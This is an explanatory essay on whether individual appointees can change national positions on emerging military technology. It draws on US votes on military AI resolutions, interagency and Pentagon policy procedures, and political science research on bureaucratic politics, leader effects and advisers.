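# How Much Individual Appointees Change National Positions on Emerging Military Technology

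## How a national position is made and what counts as changing it

A national position on a military technology is the set of formal commitments a government has made about which weapons it will build or forgo, what it will let companies sell abroad, and which treaties it will sign. Governments record these commitments in treaties, votes, statutes, regulations, directives and official statements. Some of the people who write them are career officials, the civil servants, diplomats and officers who stay when administrations change. Others are appointees, whom the political leadership chooses and who usually leave with it. Historians and political scientists have long disagreed about how much one appointee can change a position that a whole government has settled on.

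It can be hard to identify who changed a national position, as two votes on military artificial intelligence (AI) show. In 2024 the United States voted for the UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024), a resolution on the responsible use of military AI. A year later it was one of only five states to vote against a similar text, as Klare (2025) reported in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Between the votes, Donald Trump had become president and new people had filled most senior posts. In the United States' *Explanation of vote*, diplomats attributed the change to Trump, citing his administration's promise to "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". But presidents rarely draft explanations of vote. Somebody below Trump had to notice the resolution, recommend a no and get the recommendation approved, and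 the published documents do not name that person.

### Who takes part

In the United States the president decides, and he can organize his advice largely as he likes. Trump did so on his first day back in office, in the White House's *Organization of the National Security Council and Subcommittees* (2025). The National Security Council (NSC) is the committee of senior officials that weighs foreign and defense questions for the president. Its voting members include the vice president, the secretaries of state, defense, treasury and energy, and the national security adviser, a White House aide who needs no Senate confirmation. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officer, attends as a non-voting adviser, as do the heads of the intelligence services. The chairman can therefore argue against a change in weapons policy but cannot formally block it in the NSC.

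Career officials do most of the staff work. Julia Curlee, who ran the council's intelligence directorate until April 2025, describes in *The Purge* (2026) how diplomats, officers and intelligence analysts come to the White House on loan for a year or two. They bring their home agencies' knowledge and give those agencies a way to reach the president's staff.

Congress passes the laws and approves the money, and two-thirds of the senators present must consent before the United States joins a treaty. Companies have no formal role in the decision, but they build much of the technology and lobby hard over it. Klare thought the 2025 vote echoed technology executives' claim that even mild international controls threaten AI development. Allies also try to influence the position from outside. The Netherlands and South Korea sponsored the 2025 resolution, and the American delegation thanked the sponsors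 for their engagement while explaining why it had voted no.

### From a draft to a decision

*DoW Issuances Program* (2026) sets out the steps a Pentagon office would follow to rewrite, for example, the department's policy on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a further human command. (DoW stands for Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) A staff officer drafts the text and clears it within the office, with no deadline. A directives staff checks the draft, and the office revises it. Other interested parts of the department then have 30 workdays to agree, comment or object. The drafters deal with the comments, the department's lawyers have another 30 workdays to review the result, security reviewers clear it for release, and a senior official signs it. After the drafting stage, the official timetable runs to 160 workdays,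 or nearly eight months. An optional early legal review extends it to 192.

The procedure gives dissent limited protection. The directives staff may return a signed policy unpublished if nobody told the signer about a serious unresolved objection, but an office that fails to answer should not delay the process. The secretary can also order a faster timetable, or bypass the process and set policy by memorandum.

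A proposal that touches other departments, such as a change in what American diplomats tell other governments, goes on to the interagency process. These are the meetings and clearances through which departments agree a common position before the president decides. Trump's 2025 memorandum kept the ladder that every administration has used since 1989:

1. Policy coordination committees, mostly of assistant secretaries, with a member of the NSC staff in the chair, develop the options.
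2. The Deputies Committee, which brings together the second-ranking officials of the departments, checks the analysis and decides what it can.
3. The Principals Committee does the same at cabinet level, under the national security adviser.
4. The full NSC meets under the president.

Officials have traditionally tried to settle each issue at the lowest possible level, according to Adams-Smith, a retired diplomat who managed the council's meetings and paperwork from 2011 to 2013. The principals reach consensus when every voting member present backs the same option or abstains. If they cannot agree, a formal objection from one voting member sends the question to the full NSC. One member can also insist that an issue needs the president's attention when the others would rather settle it themselves. A lone dissenter therefore cannot defeat a proposal, but can keep it from passing without the president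 considering it. The national security adviser has the subtler power to decide what goes on the agenda and who comes to the meeting.

When a decision requires a vote or signature abroad, diplomats act on written instructions. The U.S. Code's title on *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* requires American representatives at the UN to vote as the president instructs, normally through the secretary of state. An ambassador who disagrees can argue with Washington but cannot lawfully vote the other way. State Department rules likewise bar anyone from signing an agreement without a written instruction, and even a formal document empowering a negotiator to sign does not count as final permission. These rules are part of the Circular 175 procedure, named after a 1955 circular that the State Department's *Negotiation and Conclusion* (2006) codifies. Regulations in the eCFR, the online Code of Federal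 Regulations, require other agencies to notify the State Department when they make international agreements or certain non-binding arrangements.

Much of this machinery has run poorly, or not at all, since January 2025. Curlee writes that the White House dismissed 160 career staff on the administration's third day. By June the council had fewer than 50 policy experts, down from 186 at the end of Joe Biden's term, and as of July 2026 the regular assistant-secretary meetings had never resumed. She lost her own post in the firings and writes as a critic, but others describe the same shrinkage. Adams-Smith reports that a small informal circle around the president now dominates policymaking, and Axios reported in *Scoop* (2025) that Trump and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, were moving many of the council's powers to the State and Defense departments. Rubio had by then also become acting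 national security adviser. When the United States voted no in November 2025, he was therefore responsible both for gathering the departments' views on the president's instruction and, ordinarily, for transmitting it.

The council may be recovering a little. *White House to replace National Security Council’s Europe chief amid broader shake-up* (Slattery, Pamuk and Landay, 2026) reported that Rubio's allies were moving into key posts and that the council could regain some of its influence. *Sec. of State Marco Rubio Is Officially Trump's National Security Advisor* (Curtis, 2026) reported that September that Rubio had formally become national security adviser while remaining secretary of state. A thin process probably widens the gap in influence between officials near the president and everyone else. An adviser close to the president meets fewer objections, while an assistant secretary with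 a good idea no longer has the committee that used to pass it up to senior officials.

In parliamentary systems such as Britain's and Canada's, ministers normally sit in the legislature and command a majority there, so a cabinet that agrees on a position can usually pass any law it needs. Ministers argue in private and then defend the decision in public or resign. Elections replace far fewer officials than in Washington, and permanent civil servants, who hold most of the senior jobs below the ministers, can initiate changes in position. In *Changing Course* (1990), the political scientist Charles Hermann cites an account of Canada's move toward greater independence from the United States in the early 1970s, in which two units of the foreign ministry took the initiative and the cabinet "basically responded".

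### Instruments, and who can change them

An instrument is the legal or administrative form a position takes, and it determines how many people have to agree before the position can change.

| Instrument | What it is | Who can change it in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | A binding agreement between states | The president with two-thirds of the Senate, to join; presidents have withdrawn without asking the Senate |
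| Statute | A law | Congress and the president, or two-thirds of both houses over a veto |
| Regulation | Rules that bind companies and the public, under powers from a statute | The responsible department, subject to the courts |
| Executive order or presidential memorandum | An order from the president to the executive branch | The president alone |
| Pentagon directive | Department-wide policy of special interest to the secretary | The secretary or deputy secretary |
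| Pentagon instruction | Policy within one area, such as research or personnel | The senior official in charge of that area, after coordination |
| Secretary's policy memorandum | Pentagon policy outside the normal process | The secretary |
| UN vote | A recorded choice on a resolution | The president, by instruction |

Very few people can change a position with one signature. The president can do it with an order, a memorandum or a voting instruction. The secretary of war can do it inside the Pentagon, for as long as the president allows. An under secretary can sign an instruction, but only after other offices have given their views. Everyone else has to persuade one of these people.

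An instrument that one person can change is easy for a successor to undo. Biden set his policy on AI in national security by presidential memorandum, NSM-25, and Trump rescinded it in June 2026 with his own memorandum, NSPM-11 (summarized in Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution*, 2026). Pentagon directives and instructions tend to last longer, because an office has to repeat the 160-workday process to replace one. Staff are supposed to check each one every year against the current administration's policies, but a policy that nobody objects to can stay in force for a decade.

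All of these instruments record declared policy, meaning what a government says it will or will not do with a weapon. They do not record what it builds, buys and uses. An official may change either the declaration or the programs without changing the other.

### How large is the change?

Scholars of foreign policy have several scales for measuring change. Haesebrouck and Joly call Hermann's the most influential. It has four levels, here with an invented example of each from military technology:

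- Adjustment: the government puts in more or less effort, or changes slightly whom the policy covers, and keeps the same methods and purposes. It adds a few countries to a list of restricted buyers, say.
- Program change: the methods change and the purpose does not. A government gives up on a treaty and tries to get the same restraint through a voluntary code.
- Goal change: the government replaces or drops the purpose itself. Having worked for a ban on a weapon, it decides to build the weapon.
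- Orientation change: the country's whole approach to the world shifts, and many policies move together. A decision about one weapon cannot amount to this by itself, though it may be part of it.

Hermann counts any change above adjustment as a major redirection. He illustrates the scale with American policy in Vietnam. Washington's growing military aid in the late 1950s and early 1960s was a series of adjustments. Sending combat troops in 1965 and later handing the fighting back to the South Vietnamese were program changes, because the aim was still a South Vietnam independent of the North. The goal changed only when American leaders accepted that the South might fall and chose not to return. Hermann was writing about governments that correct their own course in office, and he deliberately set aside changes that come with a new regime. His levels apply to those changes too, because they measure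 the size of a change regardless of its cause.

The 2025 UN vote falls somewhere between a program change and a goal change. The US delegation said it welcomed talks on military AI outside the UN and took credit for the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons and its ethical principles for AI, both of which predate 2025. This suggests a change of method, but the delegation's objection to any "global governance regime" reads more like a change of purpose. Based on the wording alone, program change is the safer label.

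Hermann infers from earlier research that resistance inside a government grows with the size of the change, and that overcoming it takes individuals who know how to get around the organization. The best support he cites is eight case studies of countries that realigned their foreign policy. In seven of them, the personality and perceptions of decision-makers were a powerful explanation. Because all eight countries changed course, the cases cannot show how often equally determined people tried and failed. The American withdrawal from Afghanistan gives a better sense of how strong the resistance can be. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), resistance to leaving was enormous despite years of failure, and it took an outsider president to begin the withdrawal and an insider to complete it.

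### Four questions for every case

Crediting a change to a person means ruling out other explanations. Hermann lists four sources of change: a determined leader, a group of advocates inside the bureaucracy, a shift in the domestic groups whose support the government needs, and a shock from abroad. Several can operate at once, and an appointee may only have drafted the new position.

1. What was the position before the official arrived, and what was it afterwards? The comparison has to take in the range of views that the government already held, because an official can argue loudly for change while the result stays inside that range. That outcome is absorption. The starting point matters as well. Small Wars Journal compared Trump's June 2026 memorandum with Biden's and saw speed replacing caution. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, compared it with Trump's own earlier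 policy and saw a turn toward caution. Both descriptions can be right, and an adviser who arrived in early 2026 could claim credit only for the change that Klare describes.

2. Would another holder of the post have done the same? Nobody can rerun the appointment, so the evidence has to be indirect: what the other candidates for the job had said, what the predecessor was already preparing, what officials elsewhere in the government wanted. For the 2025 vote the answer is probably yes, since Trump had made American dominance in AI a public goal and any secretary of state of his would have had to work within it.

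3. Did the leader choose the official for that view? If so, the change may belong to the leader, which is the selection problem. Dates help here. A leader who held the view before the appointment has a stronger claim to it than one who adopted it after months of the official's memos. In 2025 the White House made little secret of its criteria: it told Axios that it was cutting the council's staff to remove a "Deep State", long-serving officials who in its view did not share the president's vision.

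4. Did the change last? Durability has two thresholds: the official's departure and the administration's. Hermann, writing as the Cold War ended, asked whether Soviet policy would stay changed if Mikhail Gorbachev no longer held power. Drawing on the political scientist Kjell Goldmann, he also names three things that bear on how likely a policy is to change: how far the government has committed itself to it, how much support it has among domestic groups, and how much it matters in the struggle for power at home. Biden's AI memorandum lasted about 19 months, and for most of that time the president in office was Trump.

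## Theories of how much an official can matter

Theorists of foreign policy have disagreed since the 1960s about whether a change of official can cause a change of position. Most had wars and crises in mind, and few wrote about weapons treaties or AI. Their theories still imply different predictions about what happens to a government's position if it replaces the official in charge of an issue and nothing else changes.

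### The post or the person

The theory of bureaucratic politics holds that officials' positions depend on their jobs, an idea summed up in the slogan "where you stand depends on where you sit". Its best-known version is in *Essence of Decision* (1971), a book about the Cuban missile crisis by the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison. Allison argued that a government's decision usually comes out of bargaining among senior officials and may be one that none of them wanted. Each official runs an organization that needs money, staff and a mission, and spends the day reading that organization's reports. A secretary of state and a secretary of defense therefore see different problems when they look at the same weapon.

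The theory works best for budgets and weapons purchases. In 1949 Congress held hearings on the B-36, an Air Force bomber that competed for money with the Navy's aircraft carriers. Admiral Arthur Radford called the bomber "a bad gamble with national security", and Stuart Symington, the secretary of the Air Force, defended it. Anyone who knew the two men's jobs could have guessed which side each would take. *Bureaucratic Politics* (1972), by Allison and Morton Halperin, a former Pentagon official, combined the bargaining with a second source of inertia, organizational routine. Hundreds of people can act together only by following set procedures, so an agency mostly does this year what it did last year.

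If officials' positions come mainly from the organization they inherit and the reports it gives them, a new official will soon argue much as the old one did. On this view, a skilled bargainer will get more of what the department wants but won't change its goals.

Krasner (1972) replied in *Are Bureaucracies Important?* that Allison had underrated the president, who picks the department heads, controls who can talk to him, and can dismiss anyone who disagrees for too long. Officials' preferences therefore depend on his from the start. Krasner also tested the claim that officials' positions follow from their departments against Allison's own case, the missile crisis. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, favored a much more peaceful response than the military did. Robert Kennedy and Theodore Sorensen, two of the most important advisers, were loyal to the president rather than to any department.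 Elder statesmen whom President Kennedy brought in, such as Dean Acheson, had no department to defend. Over Vietnam in 1966 and 1967, the secretary of defense wanted diplomacy while the secretary of state defended the military.

Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, similarly ask why a president would need to bargain with people he appointed and can dismiss. They draw on Robert Art, who pointed out in 1973 that advisers had unanimously supported using force in Korea and the Dominican Republic. When senior officials share an outlook, bargaining among them explains very little. David Welch, whose 1992 article is among the high-profile critiques Hoyt (2000) lists, doubted that an official's post determines what he wants.

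Bendor and Hammond point out that officials may quarrel because they have different goals, or because they share a goal but disagree about how to reach it. Officials who share a goal have good reason to try persuasion before trading favors. An adviser who understands a new weapon better than his colleagues could then change their minds without the backing of a department, which is hard to explain under Allison's account.

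Krasner concedes that agencies set policy where the president pays no attention, and that even an attentive president can lose control after he decides. Kennedy ordered the Navy to pull its blockade line in from 800 miles to 500, but Allison's evidence suggests the ships stayed where they were. The Navy was also forcing Soviet submarines to the surface while the president did not know it had found any.

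These concessions leave officials who work on military technology a good deal of room to influence policy. Few presidents care about the wording of a Pentagon directive or an instruction to a delegation in Geneva, so by Krasner's own reasoning their subordinates will decide it. By the same reasoning, appointees have had less influence on AI since 2025, because Trump has made American dominance a public goal. An appointee's influence also depends on the president's trust. In a University of Chicago dissertation, Tallo contrasts Richard Nixon, who kept policymaking away from the departments for fear of sabotage, with George H. W. Bush, who trusted and included them.

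### When individuals matter most

Byman and Pollack (2001), in *Let Us Now Praise Great Men*, argue that political scientists had left individuals out of their explanations of world politics for bad reasons. Their opening example is from January 1762, when Prussia was close to losing a war against Austria, France and Russia. The Russian empress Elizabeth died, and her successor Peter III, who idolized the Prussian king, made peace at once and ordered his armies home. Prussia survived and unified Germany a century later.

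The best-known argument that individuals matter little comes from Kenneth Waltz, who explained war by the structure of the international system. Waltz reasoned that human nature cannot be the cause of war because it is constant, while war comes and goes. Byman and Pollack answer that people vary a great deal in aggression, greed and appetite for risk, and that this variation can explain why some states go to war and others do not. They expect individuals to matter most when one leader holds most of the power, when institutions are in conflict, or in times of great change.

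Byman and Pollack's examples are rulers, such as a Russian emperor, so applying their argument to an assistant secretary takes an extra step. Concentrated power may make an appointee more influential if the leader listens to him, and irrelevant if not. Byman and Pollack also drew their hypotheses from the same five historical cases they use to show that individuals matter, so those cases cannot serve as an independent test. They admit another gap in their evidence, which is that aggressive leaders who never went to war may have left little trace of their aggression.

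Jervis (2013) raises the problem of evidence in the title of *Do Leaders Matter and How Would We Know?* Nobody can rerun an appointment, and the available comparisons can mislead. Governments tend to change officials when other things are changing too, such as after an election, a lost war or a scandal, so a before-and-after comparison mixes the effects of the new person with those of the new circumstances. Continuity is just as hard to interpret, because a successor may keep a position for reasons the predecessor would have rejected.

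Elizabeth's death is unusually good evidence because nobody arranged it to change Russian policy. The nearest equivalent among appointees is a sudden death or a resignation over something unrelated. Such cases are rare, and records on lower officials are patchy. Clark, Dolan and Jost (2025), in *Bureaucratic Influence in International Politics*, find that recent research has produced rich data on individual officials but left some groups understudied.

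### Offices with a mission

An official can try to set up an office that will outlast their own tenure. Drezner (2000), in *Ideas, Bureaucratic Politics, and the Crafting of Foreign Policy*, studied "missionary" institutions, whose staff agree on a goal and how to reach it. Such an office survives if it keeps its organization and founding ideas after its patrons lose power, and it thrives if government policy comes to match those ideas.

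Drezner argues that founders have to trade an office's ability to keep its mission against its influence on the rest of government. An insulated office, with its own budget, staff and promotion rules, can hire believers and resist a hostile president. But its separateness makes other departments distrust it and its own staff unwilling to compromise. An embedded office depends on a larger department for staff and information. The department may well absorb it, but if the office lasts, it can convert the offices around it.

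His example of an insulated agency is the Peace Corps, which John F. Kennedy founded in 1961 to send American volunteers to poorer countries. Nixon's chief of staff wrote in his diary that Nixon wanted to cut its budget "far enough to decimate them", and the number of volunteers and trainees fell from 15,556 in 1966 to 5,752 in 1976. Nixon's appointees folded the Corps into a larger agency and used a five-year limit on service to remove 49 percent of its country directors. They also made the staff retrain, but surveys before and after found no real change in their beliefs. John Dellenback, a later director, had helped write the law that created the larger agency, but decided once in the job that the law had been a mistake. The Corps kept its ideas but could not spread them. During the Corps's first ten years, American development aid bore no relation to how poor the receiving countries were.

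The embedded case is the State Department's human rights bureau, which opened in 1977. Career diplomats staffed it, and the department's regional bureaus withheld cables from it and blocked its initiatives. Although Jimmy Carter supported its cause, his administration never declared any government a gross violator of human rights, a step that would have required sanctions. Ronald Reagan, who had a different view of human rights, tried to weaken the bureau. Elliott Abrams, who ran it for him, made sure diplomats who served there did not lose promotions, and more capable people joined. Embassies also had to assign someone to write an annual human rights report, and the work put diplomats in touch with local activists. Most of the statistical studies Drezner cites find a stronger link between American aid and human rights under Reagan than under Carter.

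This fits poorly with Krasner's argument, which implies that a bureau should do well under a friendly president and badly under a hostile one. But the bureau's ideas may have spread because Reagan had found a use for them, which would be closer to Krasner's view. Reagan's officials had dropped economic rights from the definition of human rights, which made the bureau more useful against communist governments. The Carter administration had voted against international development aid on human rights grounds 34 percent of the time for leftist countries and 31 percent of the time for rightist countries. Under Reagan, the figures were 31 percent and 4 percent.

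Drezner also chose two bodies from which no domestic interest group made money. Such groups do make money from weapons, and he names the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) as a case that might not fit his theory. Congress and Kennedy created ACDA in 1961 with its own director and staff. The theory predicts that an insulated agency like this will keep its ideas but have little influence, yet ACDA had considerable influence for a time. It supplied the negotiators and technical drafting that treaties needed. Its director, Gerard Smith, led the American delegation to the first strategic arms talks with the Soviet Union, although Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, did much of the decisive bargaining through a private channel to Moscow.

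Insulation then failed to protect ACDA. After the talks, the Nixon administration cut its budget and replaced much of its senior staff. Reagan later made Kenneth Adelman, a skeptic about arms control treaties, its director. In 1999 the State Department took over its work under a law Bill Clinton had signed in 1998. ACDA was probably vulnerable because it was only half insulated. It had its own view, but its director worked under the secretary of state, and it could not finish a treaty without the Pentagon. Drezner's two types are endpoints, and an agency between them can have the influence of an embedded office for a while, then lose its people as easily as an embedded office does.

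An official who wants fewer commitments may not need an office to pursue that aim. In *Present at the destruction*, Drezner (2019) found that the first Trump administration failed to create institutions that served its aims but was better at weakening those it disliked. He concluded that some ideas are more likely than others to thrive without institutions. An appointee who opposes treaties can achieve much by leaving posts empty, whereas one who wants a treaty needs staff to negotiate it.

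### The selection problem

After 1999 the arms control bureaus reported to an under secretary of state, and from 2001 that under secretary was John Bolton, an open critic of arms control treaties. In 2002 the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited defenses against nuclear missiles since 1972. The withdrawal is hard to credit to Bolton, because George W. Bush had campaigned on building missile defenses before appointing him.

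The general argument runs as follows:

1. A leader can choose and dismiss the officials who shape a position.
2. On issues he cares about, he chooses people who share his view.
3. So when he wants a position to change, he will tend to appoint someone who wants the same change.
4. That official arrives, argues for the change and gets it.
5. Observers would see the same sequence if the official had persuaded the leader and if the official had merely carried out the leader's wishes.

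A change in position after an appointment is weak evidence that the appointee caused it, because the leader may have chosen someone who already favored the change. But leaders have no view on many weapons. They sometimes choose people for loyalty, party balance or expertise in something else, and a new secretary's opinions on landmines or encryption had nothing to do with the choice. In those cases, the appointee's views are partly a matter of chance, and a change that follows is stronger evidence of the appointee's influence.

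Leaders also sometimes choose people who disagree with them. Robert Gates, Bush's defense secretary, recalled that Barack Obama kept him in the job partly to show foreign governments that American resolve was undiminished. *Foreign Policy Appointments* (Malis 2024) models such choices mathematically. In the model, a leader comes from a hawkish or a dovish party, and neither the voters nor a foreign rival can tell whether he is a moderate or an extremist. He appoints an official, who may be more or less hawkish and more or less willing to criticize him in public. The rival then decides whether to provoke a crisis. If it does, the official privately advises the leader, who decides whether to retaliate. The official may then tell the public that the leader chose wrongly.

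The official in the model makes no decisions and influences outcomes only by informing people. A hawkish adviser can deter the rival, provided that the leader would follow the advice in a crisis. An independent official works as what Malis calls a fire alarm: the threat of public criticism pushes the leader toward what voters want. This strengthens deterrence under a dovish-party leader, whom voters suspect of being too reluctant to fight, but it restrains a hawkish-party leader and weakens deterrence. Private advice also carries more weight when the adviser could go public. An appointment that improves deterrence, the quality of advice or the leader's popularity will worsen at least one of the other two.

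The model implies that dovish-party leaders should appoint independent officials more often. Malis tested this on cabinets in 58 countries from 1963 to 2021. Dovish-party leaders were more than twice as likely as hawkish-party leaders to choose ministers from another party or no party, and both did so less often as an election approached. The pattern was clearer for defense ministers than for foreign ministers.

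These figures show that an observer cannot assume appointees agree with the leader, but they do not measure what the ministers achieved. If a dovish prime minister appoints a hawkish defense minister and the government's position hardens, the minister's advice may have caused the change, and the prime minister may have made the appointment expecting it. Selection and influence can both be real in the same case. The model describes a crisis over the use of force, with voters watching. It fits technical decisions less well, because few leaders will fear a minister's threat to go public over a clause in a technical directive.

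### Whether new technology gives individuals more room

Byman and Pollack's point about times of great change suggests that individual officials may matter more when a weapon is new. A bomber has a service that flies it, companies that build it and a settled military doctrine for using it, but a technology in its early years may have none of these. No department then has a budget to defend, so officials have no departmental interest to represent, and the president has probably not chosen anyone for their views on the technology. Drezner notes that ideas can guide people when they are uncertain, so whoever supplies the first idea about a new technology might set the country's position for years.

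There are good reasons to doubt that an individual official can matter much. Departments often respond to a new problem with an existing plan. When the missiles appeared in Cuba, the Air Force had no plan for a small strike on them, so it proposed one it already had for bombing the island ahead of an invasion. Kennedy's advisers heard talk of some 500 sorties against about 40 known missile sites. Established agencies also have more money, information and experience than a newcomer, and old ideas can guide them where there is no doctrine. Drezner cites a study of US Navy procurement by Edward Rhodes, who found that the theories of Alfred Thayer Mahan, a naval strategist of the 1890s, explained the Navy's purchases better than rivalry among its submariners, aviators and surface officers did.

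Bendor and Hammond point out that what looks like one person's innovation is often ordinary thinking in that person's profession. When environmental analysts joined the Army Corps of Engineers, they asked questions about water projects that were standard in their field but seemed alien to the engineers. An appointee from a technology company may likewise bring views that any colleague from the same company would have brought. In that case, the person who mattered would be whoever decided to recruit from that company.

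The hypothesis that an individual official can change a national position is most plausible for the short period after someone in government notices a technology and before a department has a program to protect or a president adopts it as a cause. Even then, the official's work may not last. He was able to write the position because no one had a settled interest in the technology, which also means no one has a reason to defend the position against his successor.

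| Theory | When a new official takes over | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | The successor soon argues as the predecessor did | Officials in the same post, under the same president, pull the position in different directions |
| Presidential dominance | Little changes where the president is paying attention | An official wins a lasting change that the president knew about and opposed |
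| Individuals matter in some conditions | The position moves more where power is concentrated, institutions are in conflict or circumstances are changing fast | New officials matter just as much in calm, orderly governments |
| Offices with a mission | A separate office keeps its ideas and sways few others; an embedded one loses its ideas or spreads them | Separate offices regularly convert other departments, or lose their ideas quickly |
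| Selection | The position changes only where the leader already wanted it to | The position changes after a death or an unrelated resignation, with the leader's views unchanged |
| New technology | Large changes early on, smaller ones once a department has a program | Early positions come out alike whoever drafts them |

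## Statistical studies and experiments on leaders and advisers

Much of the dispute between Allison and his critics concerns a few famous cases, above all the Cuban missile crisis. More recently, researchers have looked for patterns across hundreds of leaders and officials. They have compared countries before and after a leader's death, estimated how inclined more than a thousand American officials were to favor force, and run experiments on group decision-making. Most of this work is about heads of government or the use of force, and much of it covers only the United States during the Cold War. Whether its findings apply to positions on weapons technology is debatable.

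### Leaders who died in office

Byman and Pollack's story of the Empress Elizabeth works as evidence because nobody arranged her death to change Russian policy. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, built a statistical test on the same idea. They listed 1,108 national leaders in 130 countries from 1945 to 2000, 105 of whom died in office. They left out the 28 who were assassinated, because an assassination may be a response to a country's troubles. The other 77 died naturally or in accidents, and 57 of them had usable growth data. Jones and Olken compared average economic growth in the years before and after each of these deaths.

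Growth rises and falls whoever is in charge, so they measured each change against the country's ordinary swings. For each death, they squared the change in average growth and divided it by 2σ²/T, where σ² is the normal variance of that country's growth and T is the number of years they averaged on each side. They called the mean of these ratios J. If leaders make no difference, J should be about 1. If they do, its expected value is

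J = 1 + Tθ²(1 − ρ)/σ²

Here θ is the effect on growth of a one-standard-deviation difference in leader quality, and ρ is the correlation between the quality of one leader and the next.

Jones and Olken estimated θ at 1.5 percentage points of growth a year, a very large effect. It came entirely from autocracies and was strongest where no parties or legislature constrained the ruler, while deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect on growth. Monetary policy changed substantially after a leader's death, but the evidence on taxes, spending and trade was ambiguous. The frequency of wars did not change unusually, but wars are rare enough that the sample might have missed an effect. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, later tried to identify which leaders had mattered and found that few had a statistically significant effect of their own, so leaders can matter on average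 even when no one can say how much a particular one did.

The formula also applies to appointees. If a president replaces an official with someone similar, ρ is close to 1 and J stays close to 1, however large θ is. A position that survives an official's departure is therefore weak evidence that the official had no influence. An equivalent study of appointees would need a list of officials who died or left for reasons unconnected with policy, a measure of the national position before and after each departure, and a measure of how much each successor differed from their predecessor.

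### Former rebels and new supporters

*When Leaders Matter* (Fuhrmann and Horowitz 2013; final article published 2015) deals more directly with weapons technology. Fuhrmann and Horowitz studied 1,322 leaders in office from 1945 to 2000 to test whether former rebels were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. They counted as a rebel anyone who had tried to overthrow a government, including coup leaders such as Park Chung Hee of South Korea. They reasoned that former rebels value independence and distrust allies' promises because they know how easily a government can fall, and that they may underestimate the cost of building a bomb because they have survived great risks.

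Fuhrmann and Horowitz found that, all else being equal, former rebels were 542 percent more likely than other leaders to pursue nuclear weapons, or more than six times as likely. Countries that produce rebel leaders may also be the ones that want the bomb, because they are unstable or have dangerous neighbors. The study controlled for civil war, type of regime and irregular entry into office. The result also held when they compared leaders within the same country and when they excluded Charles de Gaulle, whose status as a rebel is debatable.

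The figure is relative, and very few leaders of any kind have started a nuclear program, so most former rebels never did. In a summary, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2015) wrote that rebel experience was "by no means the only variable" for predicting which countries would go nuclear, although they thought officials should worry more when a former rebel was in charge.

They give subordinates a smaller part. They know of no country that has made a sustained effort to build nuclear weapons without its leader's backing. Officials can still help create options for later leaders, as India's Atomic Energy Commission did in 1969 when it decided, without asking Prime Minister Indira Gandhi, to build a small reactor. The decision did not change India's declared policy.

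Also in 2015, Michaela Mattes, Brett Ashley Leeds and Royce Carroll studied votes in the UN General Assembly, where the United States changed its position on military AI between 2024 and 2025. They distinguished new leaders who relied on the same social groups as their predecessors from those with different supporters. A country's voting shifted more when the supporters changed, and less in democracies than elsewhere. This suggests that a changed vote is partly due to the coalition that brought the leader to power. By these findings, the American reversal looks large for a democracy, but a country can reverse its position on one resolution while its overall voting record barely changes.

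### The president's meetings, 1947 to 1988

In *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (2023, final version 2024), Jost, Kertzer and two other political scientists tested directly whether the people around a leader affect his decisions. They collected records of 2,685 foreign policy meetings that American presidents from Harry Truman to Ronald Reagan held with their advisers. Of these, 791 were formal National Security Council meetings and 1,894 were informal, some with only one adviser present. They excluded meetings that the president did not attend and meetings that a foreign leader did. They divided the records into 104,504 speech acts, each consisting of one person's uninterrupted words, by 1,134 speakers.

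They then needed to know how hawkish each speaker was, meaning how far he thought force effective and appropriate. Judging this from what people said in the meetings would have been circular, since the aim was to explain the meetings. They used biographies instead:

1. They started from Cold War surveys in which members of the American foreign policy elite had answered questions about their views. Fifteen of the questions measured hawkishness, for example by asking whether the American effort in Vietnam had been too limited.
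2. They trained a statistical model to predict the answers from nine facts about the respondent: gender, decade of birth, education, party, military service, combat, diplomatic experience, and whether he was currently a military officer or a career diplomat.
3. They looked up the same nine facts for all 1,134 speakers and used the model to estimate each one's score. To steady the estimates, they repeated the procedure on 1,000 random resamples of the survey and took the average.
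4. They adjusted the scores of senior officials for date, because Democrats were the more hawkish party at the start of the Cold War and Republicans were later.

The hawkishness scores predicted what people said. In a sample of 425 meetings, a speaker at the 80th percentile of hawkishness was 72 percent more likely than one at the 20th to recommend coercion or conflict. Across the whole set, the most hawkish speaker in an administration used about 73 percent fewer words about diplomacy than the least hawkish. The presidents also seem to have wanted advice. In a separate sample of 258 meetings, they asked for information or opinions in about a third of their speech acts, and people openly disagreed in 64 percent of the meetings.

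Research assistants then identified 950 decisions about adversaries that a president had approved in the meetings. They classed 702 as conflictual, ranging from verbal threats to the use of force, and 248 as cooperative. There was about one conflictual decision for every four meetings. The researchers estimated how the expected number of such decisions changed when each factor went from its lowest observed value to its highest, with the others held at their averages. They modeled the number as a Poisson variable, so the chance of at least one decision is 1 − e^(−λ), where λ is the expected number. The last column below applies that formula to their estimates.

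| Factor, from lowest to highest | Expected conflictual decisions per meeting | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Average hawkishness of everyone who spoke | 0.093 to 0.608 | 9% to 46% |
| Hawkishness of the president | 0.262 to 0.278 | 23% to 24% |
| Hawkishness of the advisers, weighted by how much each spoke | 0.136 to 0.420 | 13% to 34% |
| Recent military challenges to the United States | 0.243 to 0.248 | 22% to 22% |
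| American material power | 0.203 to 0.315 | 18% to 27% |

A shift from the most dovish set of advisers to the most hawkish roughly triples the expected number of conflictual decisions. Given the standard error, the true multiple could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5 to 6.

### Separating the advisers from the president

These figures could reflect the president's own views, since he appoints the advisers and decides whom to invite. To address this, Jost and colleagues left the president out of the advisers' average and controlled for his hawkishness separately. They also compared meetings only within the same administration, so that any fixed preference of the president would apply equally to all of them, and the effect hardly changed. Because a president might bring hawks to some meetings and diplomats to others, they controlled for the topics on the agenda. In a separate monthly analysis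 of the NSC's permanent members, they found that the United States entered more military disputes when those members were more hawkish.

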